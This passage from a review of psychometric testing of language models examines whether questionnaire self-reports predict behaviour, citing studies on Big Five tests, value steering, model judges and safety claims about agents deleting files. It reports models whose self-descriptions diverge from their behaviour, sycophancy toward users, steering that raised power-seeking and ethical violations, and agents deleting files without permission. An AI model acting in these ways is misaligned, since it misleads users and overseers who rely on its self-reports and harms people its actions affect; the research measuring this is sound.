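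Human constructs seem more likely to apply to the part that trained and prompted expression share. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with similar values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting values such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. The shared directions formed a similar arrangement that matched the theory's four broad groups of values fairly well (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7).

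This could mean only that the model understands value words, without holding those values. But the directions also affected behaviour outside the questionnaires. In a benchmark of text-based games, pushing a model towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and pushing it towards benevolence reduced both. As with persona vectors, this doesn't show that a model's everyday behaviour comes from the same directions.

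### The argument against human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show zero, but nobody would infer that the robot had died.

1. A psychological test is more than a list of questions. Its developers select and score the items with a statistical model that they have fitted to a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.
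2. Language models do not belong to that population, so the items may have different loadings and the scores a different meaning.
3. The constructs summarize human behaviour, which depends on having a body and a social life. Even if the loadings happened to match, human traits might not be the right way to describe models.
4. A test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Researchers have to establish both for models, and a score by itself establishes neither.
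5. Human-like averages are not good evidence, because they are too easy to obtain. In one sample, human averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item of a balanced questionnaire will score 3.
6. Interpreting a model's score as a human trait is therefore unjustified, and researchers should develop tests specifically for AI.

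No average score on a personality test could count against the claim that a model has a personality. If the model's average is close to the human one, a researcher can call the model human-like, and if it isn't, the researcher can say that the model has an unusual personality. A good test would be one the claim could fail, such as a prediction about which items should correlate.

The existence condition is harder to assess. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues illustrate it with working memory, which psychologists proposed in 1974 and then spent decades distinguishing from short-term memory. If researchers had to wait that long before using a test, they would have to give up many human tests as well. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues also point out that causes are easier to study in models, because researchers can change a model's training, context or parameters and see how its scores change.

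The conclusion is also broader than the premises. The premises show that nobody can assume a human test works for models, but Sühr, Dorner and colleagues allow that a score could be meaningful if researchers revalidated the construct and the measurement model. Researchers could meet that requirement by adapting a human test and checking it thoroughly. Whether to adapt a human test or write a new one is then a practical question of which is more likely to produce a useful test.

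### Validity for a particular use

One reply is that validity belongs to an interpretation of test scores, not to the test. Shepard (2016) recommends organizing validation research around particular uses. Claiming that GPT-5 is more agreeable than most people requires scalar invariance between people and GPT-5, while claiming that one model is more agreeable than another requires invariance only between models. A company that wants to know whether a new system prompt has made its chatbot friendlier could do without either kind of invariance, as long as changes in the score track changes in the chatbot's conversations.

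This reply does not justify the many existing studies that compare models with human averages, because that interpretation needs the strongest evidence. The weaker interpretations need evidence too, and showing that a questionnaire works for people doesn't provide it.

Another reply is that human constructs may be useful even if models don't have human psychology. Ye and colleagues argue that measuring patterns in models' outputs matters for user experience and safety, since models increasingly interact with people. Customers who find a chatbot rude or pushy already describe it in human terms, so a company could reasonably want a measure of agreeableness that matches their impressions.

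But such a measure would probably differ from a self-report questionnaire. The natural evidence would be whether people who talk to the chatbot rate it similarly, and whether those ratings hold in other conversations. Ye and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that a construct means the same thing in models as in people. They compare this assumption to a known mistake in cross-cultural psychology, where researchers use one culture's questionnaire in another without checking that the concept exists there.

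### Constructs built for models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues would prefer to start with how models differ. Anxiety and trust might be meaningless for models, while other useful traits might have no human counterpart. Contreras took this approach with the chatbot questionnaire, whose five factors include verbosity and guardedness.

The main weakness so far is that different methods find different factors. Ye and colleagues note that two attempts to derive a system of values from models' answers reached different structures, just as studies of ability have found either one general factor or three separate ones. One of the two systems comes from Ye's own research, where it reportedly worked better than Schwartz's on several tasks. But outperforming a human theory doesn't show that a construct is the right one, since several alternatives might do so.

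Some disagreement is inevitable because factor analysis can only find patterns among the items that researchers include. For example, it can't find an honesty factor if no item concerns honesty. The results also depend on the choice of models and how many factors the researcher keeps.

Researchers could test rival constructs on the same models. For example, verbosity in Contreras's questionnaire sounds similar to the talkative factor that Zhao and colleagues found in agents' language, but the questionnaire relies on models' self-reports, while the talkative factor comes from text that models produced while working. If the two are the same trait, models' scores on them should correlate strongly with each other and less with guardedness. A weak correlation could mean that the self-reports are inaccurate, or that wordiness in conversation is a different tendency from wordiness while working.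 Measuring the length of the models' replies in ordinary conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

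## Criterion validity: whether scores predict behaviour

Contreras counted the words in models' replies to casual requests and compared each model's average with its self-reported verbosity. The correlation across 25 models was only 0.12, so a model that describes itself as wordy doesn't necessarily write long answers.

Criterion validity is the evidence that a score agrees with or predicts something outside the test, such as the length of a model's replies. When people use a score to anticipate behaviour, this evidence matters most because it tests the prediction they intend to make. Good reliability, balanced items and a clear factor structure make successful prediction more likely, but a questionnaire can have all of them and still fail to predict behaviour. A company that wants to know whether an agent will delete files without asking needs a questionnaire that predicts deletions, even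 if it is clumsy in other ways.

Psychometricians call the outside standard the criterion. Every available criterion has errors of its own, as the example of caution shows.

| Criterion | Example | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | People read a model's replies and rate their caution | Raters disagree, and each can read only a few replies |
| Model judges | Other language models rate the replies | Judges may share a bias with the model under test |
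| Text measures | Software counts warnings in the replies | The count is exact, but warnings may not amount to caution |
| Decisions in tasks | The model accepts or declines gambles | The task may not resemble real use |
| Records of agent work | Logs show whether the agent asked before deleting files | Tasks and harnesses differ, and dangerous moments are rare |

Random error, such as disagreement between raters, can hide a real relationship between score and criterion. A bias that affects both can make a worthless score look valid.

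### Self-reports of 25 models against their behaviour

Most earlier comparisons of self-report and behaviour used human personality tests. When these tests failed to predict what models did, the models might have described themselves badly, or traits such as extraversion might have been the wrong way to describe a model. To separate these explanations, Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing with a mistaken user or adding unrequested detail. The items consist of the 240 statements that yielded the five factors, with alphas of at least 0.93, and 60 scenarios with four possible replies. The 25 models came from 17 developers.

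For the behavioural measure, the same models each replied five times to each of 20 casual requests, four per factor. The requests invited a behaviour without requiring it. For example, one asked for restaurant recommendations, where a bold model could be opinionated. This produced 2,500 replies. A sample of 300 was rated by 151 people, and each model's human score is based on a median of 37 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged the full set, except for replies from their own developer's models.

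The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The last two columns concern the reliability of the human ratings and a correction for it.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
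| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | | |

People and judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models therefore differed in ways that a good questionnaire could have predicted, but their self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Guardedness is the clearest example because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, and people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

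The average correlation is estimated more precisely than the correlations for individual factors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a moderate relationship across the five factors as a whole. The interval for boldness runs from −0.33 to 0.47, so self-reported boldness could be useless or quite informative. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

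The gap may also arise partly because models respond differently in surveys and in conversation. When models chose between replies to a scenario instead of rating statements, their ranking was almost unrelated to their ranking on the rating items (average correlation −0.07), although both kinds of item covered the same behaviours. This explanation would make the gap less informative about models' self-knowledge, but surveys would still predict conversations poorly.

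Text measures gave similar results without any raters. Self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.26 with the number of disclaimers in a model's replies and at 0.35 with the number of offers to do more. Only the correlation with offers had an interval that excluded zero, and only just. Contreras discarded the count of refusal phrases. It correlated at 0.39 with self-reported guardedness, but human raters judged models that used more of these phrases to be less guarded (−0.42), probably because the software was picking up polite deflections.

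### Correcting for unreliability

Since unreliability weakens correlations, researchers who know how reliable both measures are can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

Contreras estimated the split-half reliability of the human verbosity ratings at 0.31. Even a perfect questionnaire could therefore be expected to correlate with those ratings at no more than about 0.56, the square root of 0.31. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by √0.31 corrects for the unreliable ratings and gives about 0.72, which matches the reported 0.71 apart from rounding. The self-report scores were almost perfectly repeatable (0.994), so their reliability hardly affects the calculation.

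On this estimate, self-reported verbosity would be a good predictor of how verbose people find a model, if enough people rated enough replies. But the correction increases the uncertainty as well as the correlation. The interval for the observed 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the data barely constrain the corrected value. The reliability of 0.31 is also an estimate, and if the true figure were 0.50, the corrected correlation would be 0.57.

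The correction makes little difference for the other factors, because dividing a number near zero by 0.56 or 0.79 leaves it near zero. So noise in the ratings can't explain why self-reported guardedness failed to predict guarded behaviour.

The correction suits an unreliable criterion better than an unreliable questionnaire. A company cares about how an agent really behaves, so it makes sense to remove the raters' noise from the estimate. But it has to decide using the questionnaire scores it has, including their noise.

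### Model judges as the criterion

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often let language models do the rating. This would have led Contreras to the wrong conclusion about responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Self-reported responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by language models, enough to make the questionnaire look valid, but only 0.18 with ratings by people.

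Judges rated all the replies and people rated only a sample, so part of the difference may come from noise in the human ratings. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation only from 0.18 to 0.26. The judges and the models may also have learned similar patterns in training for how a helpful assistant sounds. The judges would then give higher ratings to replies from models that also describe themselves in those terms. Reply length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the match, since the correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for them.

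A calculation can test whether such a shared bias is needed to explain how the ratings and self-reports correlate. Suppose that one real quality, responsiveness, explains all three correlations, and that its correlations with self-report, judges and people are a, b and c. Self-report and judges then correlate at ab, judges and people at bc, and self-report and people at ac. Because b² can't exceed 1, ac must be at least ab × bc, which here is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation between self-report and people is lower, at 0.18, but the confidence interval for the gap includes zero. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is significant when tested directly (p = 0.04), but would not be after correction for testing five factors. It is reasonable to suspect a shared bias, but these results from 25 models don't establish one.

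The warning still holds, because the usual safeguards would have missed the problem. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all have the same bias. Checking the judges against people isn't enough either, since their ratings agreed at 0.59 on responsiveness but led to different conclusions about whether self-report was valid. Researchers who use judges should therefore repeat the validity test with human ratings, at least on a sample. Judges can also have cruder biases. Their verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges were mostly measuring length.

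### Personality and prejudice tests against decisions

Researchers who give models human tests have mostly compared the scores with the models' decisions in tasks. In *The Personality Illusion*, 12 instruction-tuned models answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then did text versions of tasks from psychology. In a card game, they were told that some of the 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. They also matched the names of social groups with good or bad attributes, twice stated their confidence in their answers to factual questions, and reconsidered moral dilemmas after a user disagreed with them.

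Studies of people suggest which direction most of these relationships should take. For example, people with better self-regulation usually take fewer risks. Among the models, about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, about what would be expected by chance. Qwen3-235B was the only model whose result was clearly above chance, with 82% of all its links, significant or not, in the expected direction.

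This is weaker evidence against self-report than it appears. Each model's data came from 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repeated run, so the analysis largely tests whether small changes in a model's self-description accompany changes in its behaviour. A model could describe itself accurately on average and still fail this test.

A persona experiment in the same paper is harder to dismiss because it changed the self-reports a great deal. Self-reported agreeableness distinguished runs with an agreeable persona from ordinary runs, with regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 depending on the style of prompt. Sycophancy, which goes with agreeableness in people, distinguished them poorly (−0.05 to 0.32). A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the questionnaire answers but not how the model played the card game. Serapio-García and colleagues had found that personas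 changed social media posts as well as questionnaire answers, so a persona may affect a model's style more than its decisions.

Jung and colleagues studied behaviour with more obvious consequences. Their models answered established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. Each model then wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, and software counted the gender-stereotyped words. The models also recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to white and Black users, and the researchers compared how prosperous the suggested areas were. Finally, the models gave advice on 227 moral dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice favoured.

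Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another as theory predicts. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). But the scores did not predict behaviour. Correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour in the tasks were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that scored lower on these questionnaires tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire but wrote the most stereotyped letters of the 16 models compared.

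The tasks may partly explain these results. The list of stereotypically female words includes "her", which any letter about Kelly will contain, and the models' scores for the letters range only from 1.42 to 1.75. In the housing task, a model with little information about Chicago can't steer anybody towards its better areas. Gemma 3 1B treated white and Black users almost identically (a difference of 0.01), while the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B had the biggest difference (3.21). If larger models have more information about cities and have also learned to reject racist statements, the correlation will be negative even though the questionnaire doesn't measure racism in reverse. The questionnaire would still be a poor way to choose a model for housing advice.

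### Behavioural measures checked on people

A task may also fail to bring out the trait it is supposed to test. Two studies guarded against this by first checking that their behavioural measures were related to questionnaire scores in people.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used 104 real questions from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. Earlier ratings by 681 people had linked the replies to the values and traits of those who identified with them. The researchers calculated how probable each reply was for eight open models, and used these probabilities to rank the values and traits within each model. Benevolence, for example, ranks high for a model that gives high probabilities to replies linked to it. They compared each ranking with the one from the same model's questionnaire answers.

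Two questionnaires on the same ten values produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, and two Big Five questionnaires reached 0.77. Agreement between questionnaires and replies was much lower, at 0.28 to 0.31 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for personality traits. The replies were still related to the questionnaires, because people tended to identify with replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles.

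The criterion is limited because it measures the probability of fixed replies, not what a model would write. Longer replies also have lower total probabilities, regardless of what they express. When Song and colleagues adjusted for length, the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained significant.

Song and colleagues also found that models could usually tell which trait a questionnaire item measured but could barely do so for the everyday replies, which likely explains the gap. They therefore rewrote the questionnaire items to make the traits less obvious. "Is talkative", for instance, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. With the rewritten items, the traits explained 24% of the variation in Big Five answers, down from 49%, and the questionnaires agreed better with the reply-based rankings. Some of the structure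 in models' answers thus seems to come from recognizing what an item is about.

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, developed 11 short scenarios, each for one narrow part of a Big Five trait. A respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains it. They revised the scenarios over three rounds until people's answers to each one correlated significantly with their matching questionnaire score. The final correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. These may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept the scenarios that worked and didn't test them on new participants.

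GPT-5.4 scored the answers of 14 models on five traits, each from 1 to 5. On a sample of 200 human and model responses, 98.5% of its scores were within one point of the human annotators' median, so a model judge can work well with a detailed rubric and a narrow task. Yang and colleagues then averaged the squared differences between each model's self-report and behaviour across the five traits. This gap was 0.445 for people and ranged from 0.189 to 2.170 for models, 11 of which had a larger gap than people. Thirteen models described themselves as less neurotic than they behaved. GLM-5 had the largest discrepancy, with a self-report of 1.08 and a behavioural score of 3.39.

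A small gap between self-report and behavioural scores can be misleading. Qwen3-1.7B had the smallest gap, mainly because its scores on both measures stayed near the middle of the scale. The gap also doesn't measure how well self-report predicts behaviour. If every model's behavioural score were exactly one point below its self-report score, self-report would predict behaviour perfectly despite the gap.

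Correlating the published averages across the 14 models is a more direct test. Self-report and behaviour correlate at about 0.45 for conscientiousness, about −0.42 for neuroticism, and between −0.17 and 0.08 for the other three traits. None of these correlations is statistically significant, because with 14 models the threshold is about 0.53 in either direction. The traits that Zhao and colleagues found in records of agent work were also almost uncorrelated with questionnaire scores.

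### Broad traits and specific intentions

Personality questionnaires don't predict single acts very well in people either. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20. We wouldn't expect an extraversion score to predict how many cards someone turns over in one game, so it seems unfair to call models incoherent when their scores don't predict this either. This is a good objection to conclusions drawn from *The Personality Illusion*, and it comes from a team that includes all of that paper's researchers.

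It is less effective against Contreras, whose items describe chatbot behaviour and whose criterion averages over many replies. Averages should be easier to predict than single acts because differences between situations partly cancel out.

Kocielnik and colleagues replaced the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior. In this theory, people's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Their questions concern one action in one setting, such as flipping cards carefully in a card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

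The study tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, with tasks much like those in the earlier paper. Each model answered the questions and did the tasks under 54 combinations of settings, such as temperature and system prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated the correlation within each model and averaged it across models. The table uses intention as the predictor, except for honesty, where the theory's main predictor was attitude.

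| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When a model did the task in the same conversation as the questionnaire, specific questions predicted behaviour much better than broad traits. Across the three tasks other than implicit bias, answers to specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, close to the human figure, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the best Big Five traits.

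When the questionnaire and the task are in the same conversation, however, the model's questionnaire answers remain in its context during the task. For sycophancy, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when the two were measured in separate conversations. The self-reports were fairly similar in both arrangements (0.59), but the sycophantic behaviour was unrelated across them (−0.02). Answering questions about sycophancy apparently changed how the model behaved. A chatbot in ordinary use has no completed questionnaire in its context, so a correlation that depends on one is of little use for predicting its behaviour.

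Self-report predicted behaviour best for honesty, where most of the correlation remained after the separation. It also predicted implicit bias, but in the opposite direction from what the models' answers suggested. The more firmly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with research on people who try to suppress a prejudice.

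The averages also hide large differences between models. With the four tasks pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more consistent across conversations, but did not restore the link to behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it.

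These results suggest that a questionnaire's wording matters and that the Big Five is a poor choice for predicting specific acts. They don't show that specific questions can be used to distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, because every correlation describes changes within one model as its settings vary. Comparing models would require a design like Contreras's, with questions about specific acts and many more than 11 models.

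### Adequate prediction for a safety claim

Suppose a company has two agents to choose from and picks the one with the higher self-reported caution. If scores and behaviour are jointly normally distributed across agents, the chance that it has picked the more cautious one is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation between scores and behaviour, and the arcsine is in radians. With the average correlation that Contreras found, 0.09, the chance is 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. With a correlation of 0.40 it is 63%, and with 0.71 it is 75%. Even a correlation that psychologists would consider excellent would lead the company to the less cautious agent one time in four.

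Most safety claims are also about an absolute level of risk. For example, a company might claim that its agent deletes files without permission less than once in 1,000 opportunities. A correlation between scores and behaviour cannot establish this, because the most cautious agent in a careless group may still delete too many files. To support the claim with a questionnaire, researchers would have to show that agents above a certain score stay below that rate.

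In such a demonstration, researchers would specify the behaviour, the setting and the tolerable failure rate before collecting data. They would give the questionnaire and the behavioural test in separate conversations, and the agents would use the same kind of harness as in real work. The researchers would compare questionnaire scores with what the agents did, or with ratings that people had checked. The sample would include many agents, from different model families, that had not been used to develop the questionnaire. The most important result would be how many agents passed the questionnaire and then behaved dangerously, because the overall correlation can be high even when the questionnaire misses a few dangerous agents.

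None of these questionnaires comes close to this standard, and Contreras states that the 25-model instrument is for research, not for certifying that a model is safe. A questionnaire would also have to provide information that direct tests of the behaviour do not. If an agent has 3,000 independent opportunities to delete files without permission and never does so, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about one in 1,000. Software can run this many tests automatically, and a shorter test would expose an agent that fails one time in 20. Questionnaires could still be useful for behaviour that is too rare or too dangerous to provoke in a test, but the lack of observed cases would make their predictions hard to check.

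## The thresholds between minimal and rigorous practice

Few researchers who give questionnaires to language models want to certify an agent as safe, so most studies need less evidence than certification would require. Ye and colleagues describe two tiers. A study meets the minimum for their review if it administers a scale, reports the scores, and concerns latent tendencies and not just performance. A rigorous study also tests how well the scale measures, for example by checking whether scores stay consistent when the prompt changes and by using factor analysis to look for the intended construct.

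The review sets no numerical thresholds between the tiers for the number of prompt variants, the agreement between scores or the fit of a factor model. The upper tier describes the study rather than the questionnaire. Peereboom and colleagues looked for the factors of a human personality test in GPT models and found no sensible structure, so their study was rigorous even though the scores were unusable.

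The two examples of rigour are not sufficient alone. A preference for high numbers can persist through every rewording and produce a high alpha, as Meyer and colleagues showed for response bias in general. Contreras's chatbot questionnaire had five factors with high alphas, yet it hardly predicted how people rated the models' behaviour. Ye and colleagues discuss response bias and criterion validity elsewhere in their review, so they probably meant the examples as illustrations rather than a complete checklist.

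### Published requirements

Several groups have proposed fuller requirements. *Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn et al., 2024) lists seven for giving human tests to language models. Ye and colleagues summarize them as covering reliability, validity, suitability to what the model can do, keeping items out of training data, and fairness, which includes valid comparisons, translations and transparency. Suitability matters because a small model may score low only because it can't follow the answer format. Löhn and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and found that researchers often overlooked these requirements.

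Hagendorff and colleagues added practical advice in a 2024 revision of *Machine Psychology*. According to Ye and colleagues, the revision recommends generating new items by a fixed procedure, using several versions of each task, shuffling the answer options and checking unreliable outputs by hand. It also recommends deterministic settings and prompts that improve performance. These two recommendations suit tests of ability better than tests of tendencies, which should record everyday behaviour.

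Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, studied prompting techniques rather than questionnaires, but the problems they found apply to both. They tested five techniques on six models, using 750 questions they had checked by hand. In an earlier study, telling models to think step by step had improved accuracy by about 36% on average. Vaugrante and colleagues found no average improvement, even though they included GPT-3.5, which often doesn't reason step by step unless asked. Only repeating the question had a significant benefit, and only for the two Llama 3 models.

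One of the original papers reported a relative improvement of 115% from adding emotional remarks such as "This is very important to my career". Its researchers tried 11 remarks and emphasized the most effective one. Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the paper's results over all 11 and got an improvement of 4.42% on the same group of tasks. A personality study that tried 11 prompts and reported the most striking profile would exaggerate in the same way. Vaugrante and colleagues therefore recommend, among other things, fixing methods and metrics, avoiding selective reporting, and recording model versions and test dates. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) offers software that helps with part of this, using standard configuration files that let other researchers rerun an experiment.

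The most detailed of these proposals is Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. It has six stages: define the claim, validate the instrument, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the results, and report them without overstating what they show. The evidence required depends on whether the language model serves as a research tool, a target of evaluation, a simulator of human respondents or a model of human cognition. For example, a researcher who uses a model to sort survey comments mainly has to show that it sorts them accurately, while one who claims that it thinks as people do also has to intervene in its internal workings to show that they produce the behaviour in the proposed way.

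Two of Lin's rules are easy to adopt. One is to repeat the questionnaire until the estimate is precise enough, for example until the 95% confidence interval for the mean is within 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The other is to name a construct after the behaviour measured, and to use the human label only where researchers have shown that the measurement is equivalent.

Lin illustrates the naming rule with a planned study of "LLM selfhood", renamed "self-referential response consistency". One item asks what the model would do first if a user wrote "Tell me about quantum entanglement", which might refer to physics, a metaphor or a film. This seems to measure how a model handles ambiguity, so even the modest label may be too strong. The example has no results, so it shows how to plan a validation but not whether this questionnaire would pass one.

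For human testing, three American organizations publish an older set of criteria, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014. It distinguishes five sources of validity evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Lin's requirements follow this list closely. The *Standards* also ties evidence to each intended interpretation of a score and warns against judging a test by a checklist.

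The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) takes a more numerical approach in its test review model, which helps independent reviewers grade published tests. The 2013 version treats internal consistency as inadequate below 0.70 and excellent at 0.90 or more. It treats a correlation with an outside criterion as inadequate below 0.20. These are rough guides, but the average correlation of 0.09 between Contreras's self-reports and human ratings would be well below the 0.20 threshold.

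The proposals for language models also cover problems that neither document needed to cover, such as prompt wording, sampling settings and unannounced updates. They put less emphasis on independent review. Someone buying a human test can often read an assessment by a psychologist who didn't help develop the test, whereas a company that wants a questionnaire to measure its agents' caution will usually have only the developers' paper.

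### Numerical cut-offs

Most of the usual cut-offs come from a few works on human data or simulations: Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory* (1978), Fornell and Larcker (1981) and Hulland (1999) on structural models, Hu and Bentler (1999) on fit indices, Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge (2006) on factor congruence, and Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2015) on telling constructs apart.

| Measure | Usual cut-off | Origin | Purpose |
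|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | At least 0.70 | Nunnally | Early research; Nunnally wanted at least 0.90 for important decisions about individuals |
| Factor loading | At least 0.50 | Hulland | Remove items that have little to do with the factor |
| Average variance extracted | At least 0.50 | Fornell and Larcker | Check that a factor explains at least half of the variance in its items |
| Factor congruence | 0.95 for the same factor, 0.85 for a similar one | Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge | Compare a factor between two groups |
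| CFI and TLI | At least 0.95 | Hu and Bentler | Detect a wrong factor model |
| RMSEA and SRMR | At most 0.06 and 0.08 | Hu and Bentler | Detect a wrong factor model |
| Discriminant ratio (heterotrait-monotrait) | Below 0.85 | Henseler and colleagues | Check that two scales measure different constructs |

A worse questionnaire can pass these cut-offs while a better one fails. Suppose a researcher writes six versions of "I ask before deleting files", each with a loading of 0.9 on one factor. The items correlate at 0.81, alpha is 0.96 and the factor explains 81% of their variance, so the scale passes while covering only one action. Another researcher writes six items about files, payments, medical advice and other matters, each with a loading of 0.5. These items correlate at 0.25 and have an alpha of 0.67, so the scale fails although it covers caution much better.

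Fit indices can also mislead because a wrong factor model often fits better when the items load weakly. Suppose caution is really two traits that correlate at 0.5. If every item has a loading of 0.9, items correlate at 0.81 within a trait and about 0.41 between traits, and a single-factor model fits badly. If the loadings are only 0.4, those correlations fall to 0.16 and 0.08. The single-factor model is equally wrong about the traits, but the correlations it predicts are now much closer to the actual ones, so it may pass.

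Hu and Bentler's cut-offs also come from simulations in which independent respondents answered 15 items with three underlying factors. There is little reason to expect the same values to separate correct from incorrect factor models when the respondents are 25 language models from a few families, or 500 runs of one model. Cut-offs are still useful as warnings. An alpha of 0.41 on a scale meant to measure one narrow attitude is a good reason to re-examine the items.

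### Evidence in proportion to the claim

Most psychometric work on LLMs treats the model as a target of evaluation, one of Lin's categories. But claims within this category differ greatly in how much evidence they need.

A researcher who only describes a model's answers needs the exact prompt, a dated model version and enough runs to estimate the average. A result such as "this model gave the verbosity items an average of 4.2" does not need factor analysis. Comparing two models requires more, because wording or response bias may affect them differently and the items may not work the same way for both. Predicting behaviour requires a demonstrated relationship between questionnaire answers and behaviour, preferably in models not used to develop the questionnaire. A safety decision usually requires an estimate of how often the dangerous behaviour occurs and a tolerable limit set in advance.

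A later claim doesn't necessarily have to meet all the requirements of the earlier ones. Ten items with no common factor could still predict which agents delete files, and a company that only wanted the prediction could use them. But the company would know less about why the items worked, and therefore about when they might stop working.

### Twenty-two models and 11 inventories

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova et al., November 2026) went beyond the minimum. It tested 22 models on 11 inventories in Russian, covering personality, anxiety, depression, aggression and attachment. Each model completed each inventory three times at every temperature setting.

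Fedorinina and colleagues concluded that personality scores were more stable than scores for symptoms such as anxiety, but they measured stability with the coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the mean. If two 0-to-100 scales both have a standard deviation of 4, the coefficient is 5% for a scale with a mean of 80 and 50% for one with a mean of 8. Scales on which models score low therefore look unstable. They acknowledge this problem but point out that some scales with higher means also varied a lot.

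Some evidence suggests that the scores are meaningful. Across the models, correlations between different anxiety measures ranged from 0.44 to 0.76. Depression measures agreed less well, and only one of their correlations was statistically significant. Alphas for the Big Five scales of the BFI-2 ranged from 0.75 to 0.89. Response bias is unlikely to explain these values because the inventory has equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. But each model received the whole inventory in one prompt, so it could have made later answers fit earlier ones. Some models' later explanations described trying to avoid contradictions, although such explanations may not reflect how the models produced their answers.

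The prompt limits the conclusions more than any of these statistics do. It began "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire", so the study measured how models portray a person. Fedorinina and colleagues compared several prompts before the study, but only to find the one with the fewest refusals and formatting errors. They did not test whether rewording changed the profiles, examine the factor structure or compare scores with behaviour, which they considered outside the study's scope. Eighteen of the 22 models also had elevated scores on a scale designed to detect people who present themselves too favourably, which in a person would be a reason to distrust the other answers.

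A smaller experiment compared 15 volunteers with the chatbots they regularly used. Each volunteer's scores on 40 scales were correlated with their chatbot's, and the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.88, which Fedorinina and colleagues interpret as partial alignment with users. This comparison lacks a baseline. If most people and most chatbots score low on depression and higher on openness, a volunteer's profile will also resemble that of a chatbot used by someone else. Correlating each volunteer's scores with those of the other 14 volunteers' chatbots would show how much of the similarity is specific to volunteers and their own chatbots.

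The study supports a claim such as "when told in Russian to answer as a human, these models ranked similarly on different measures of anxiety". It does not support the paper's statement that language models "develop stable personality patterns" if this means patterns that would appear without the instruction or outside a questionnaire.

### Four models and four kinds of validity

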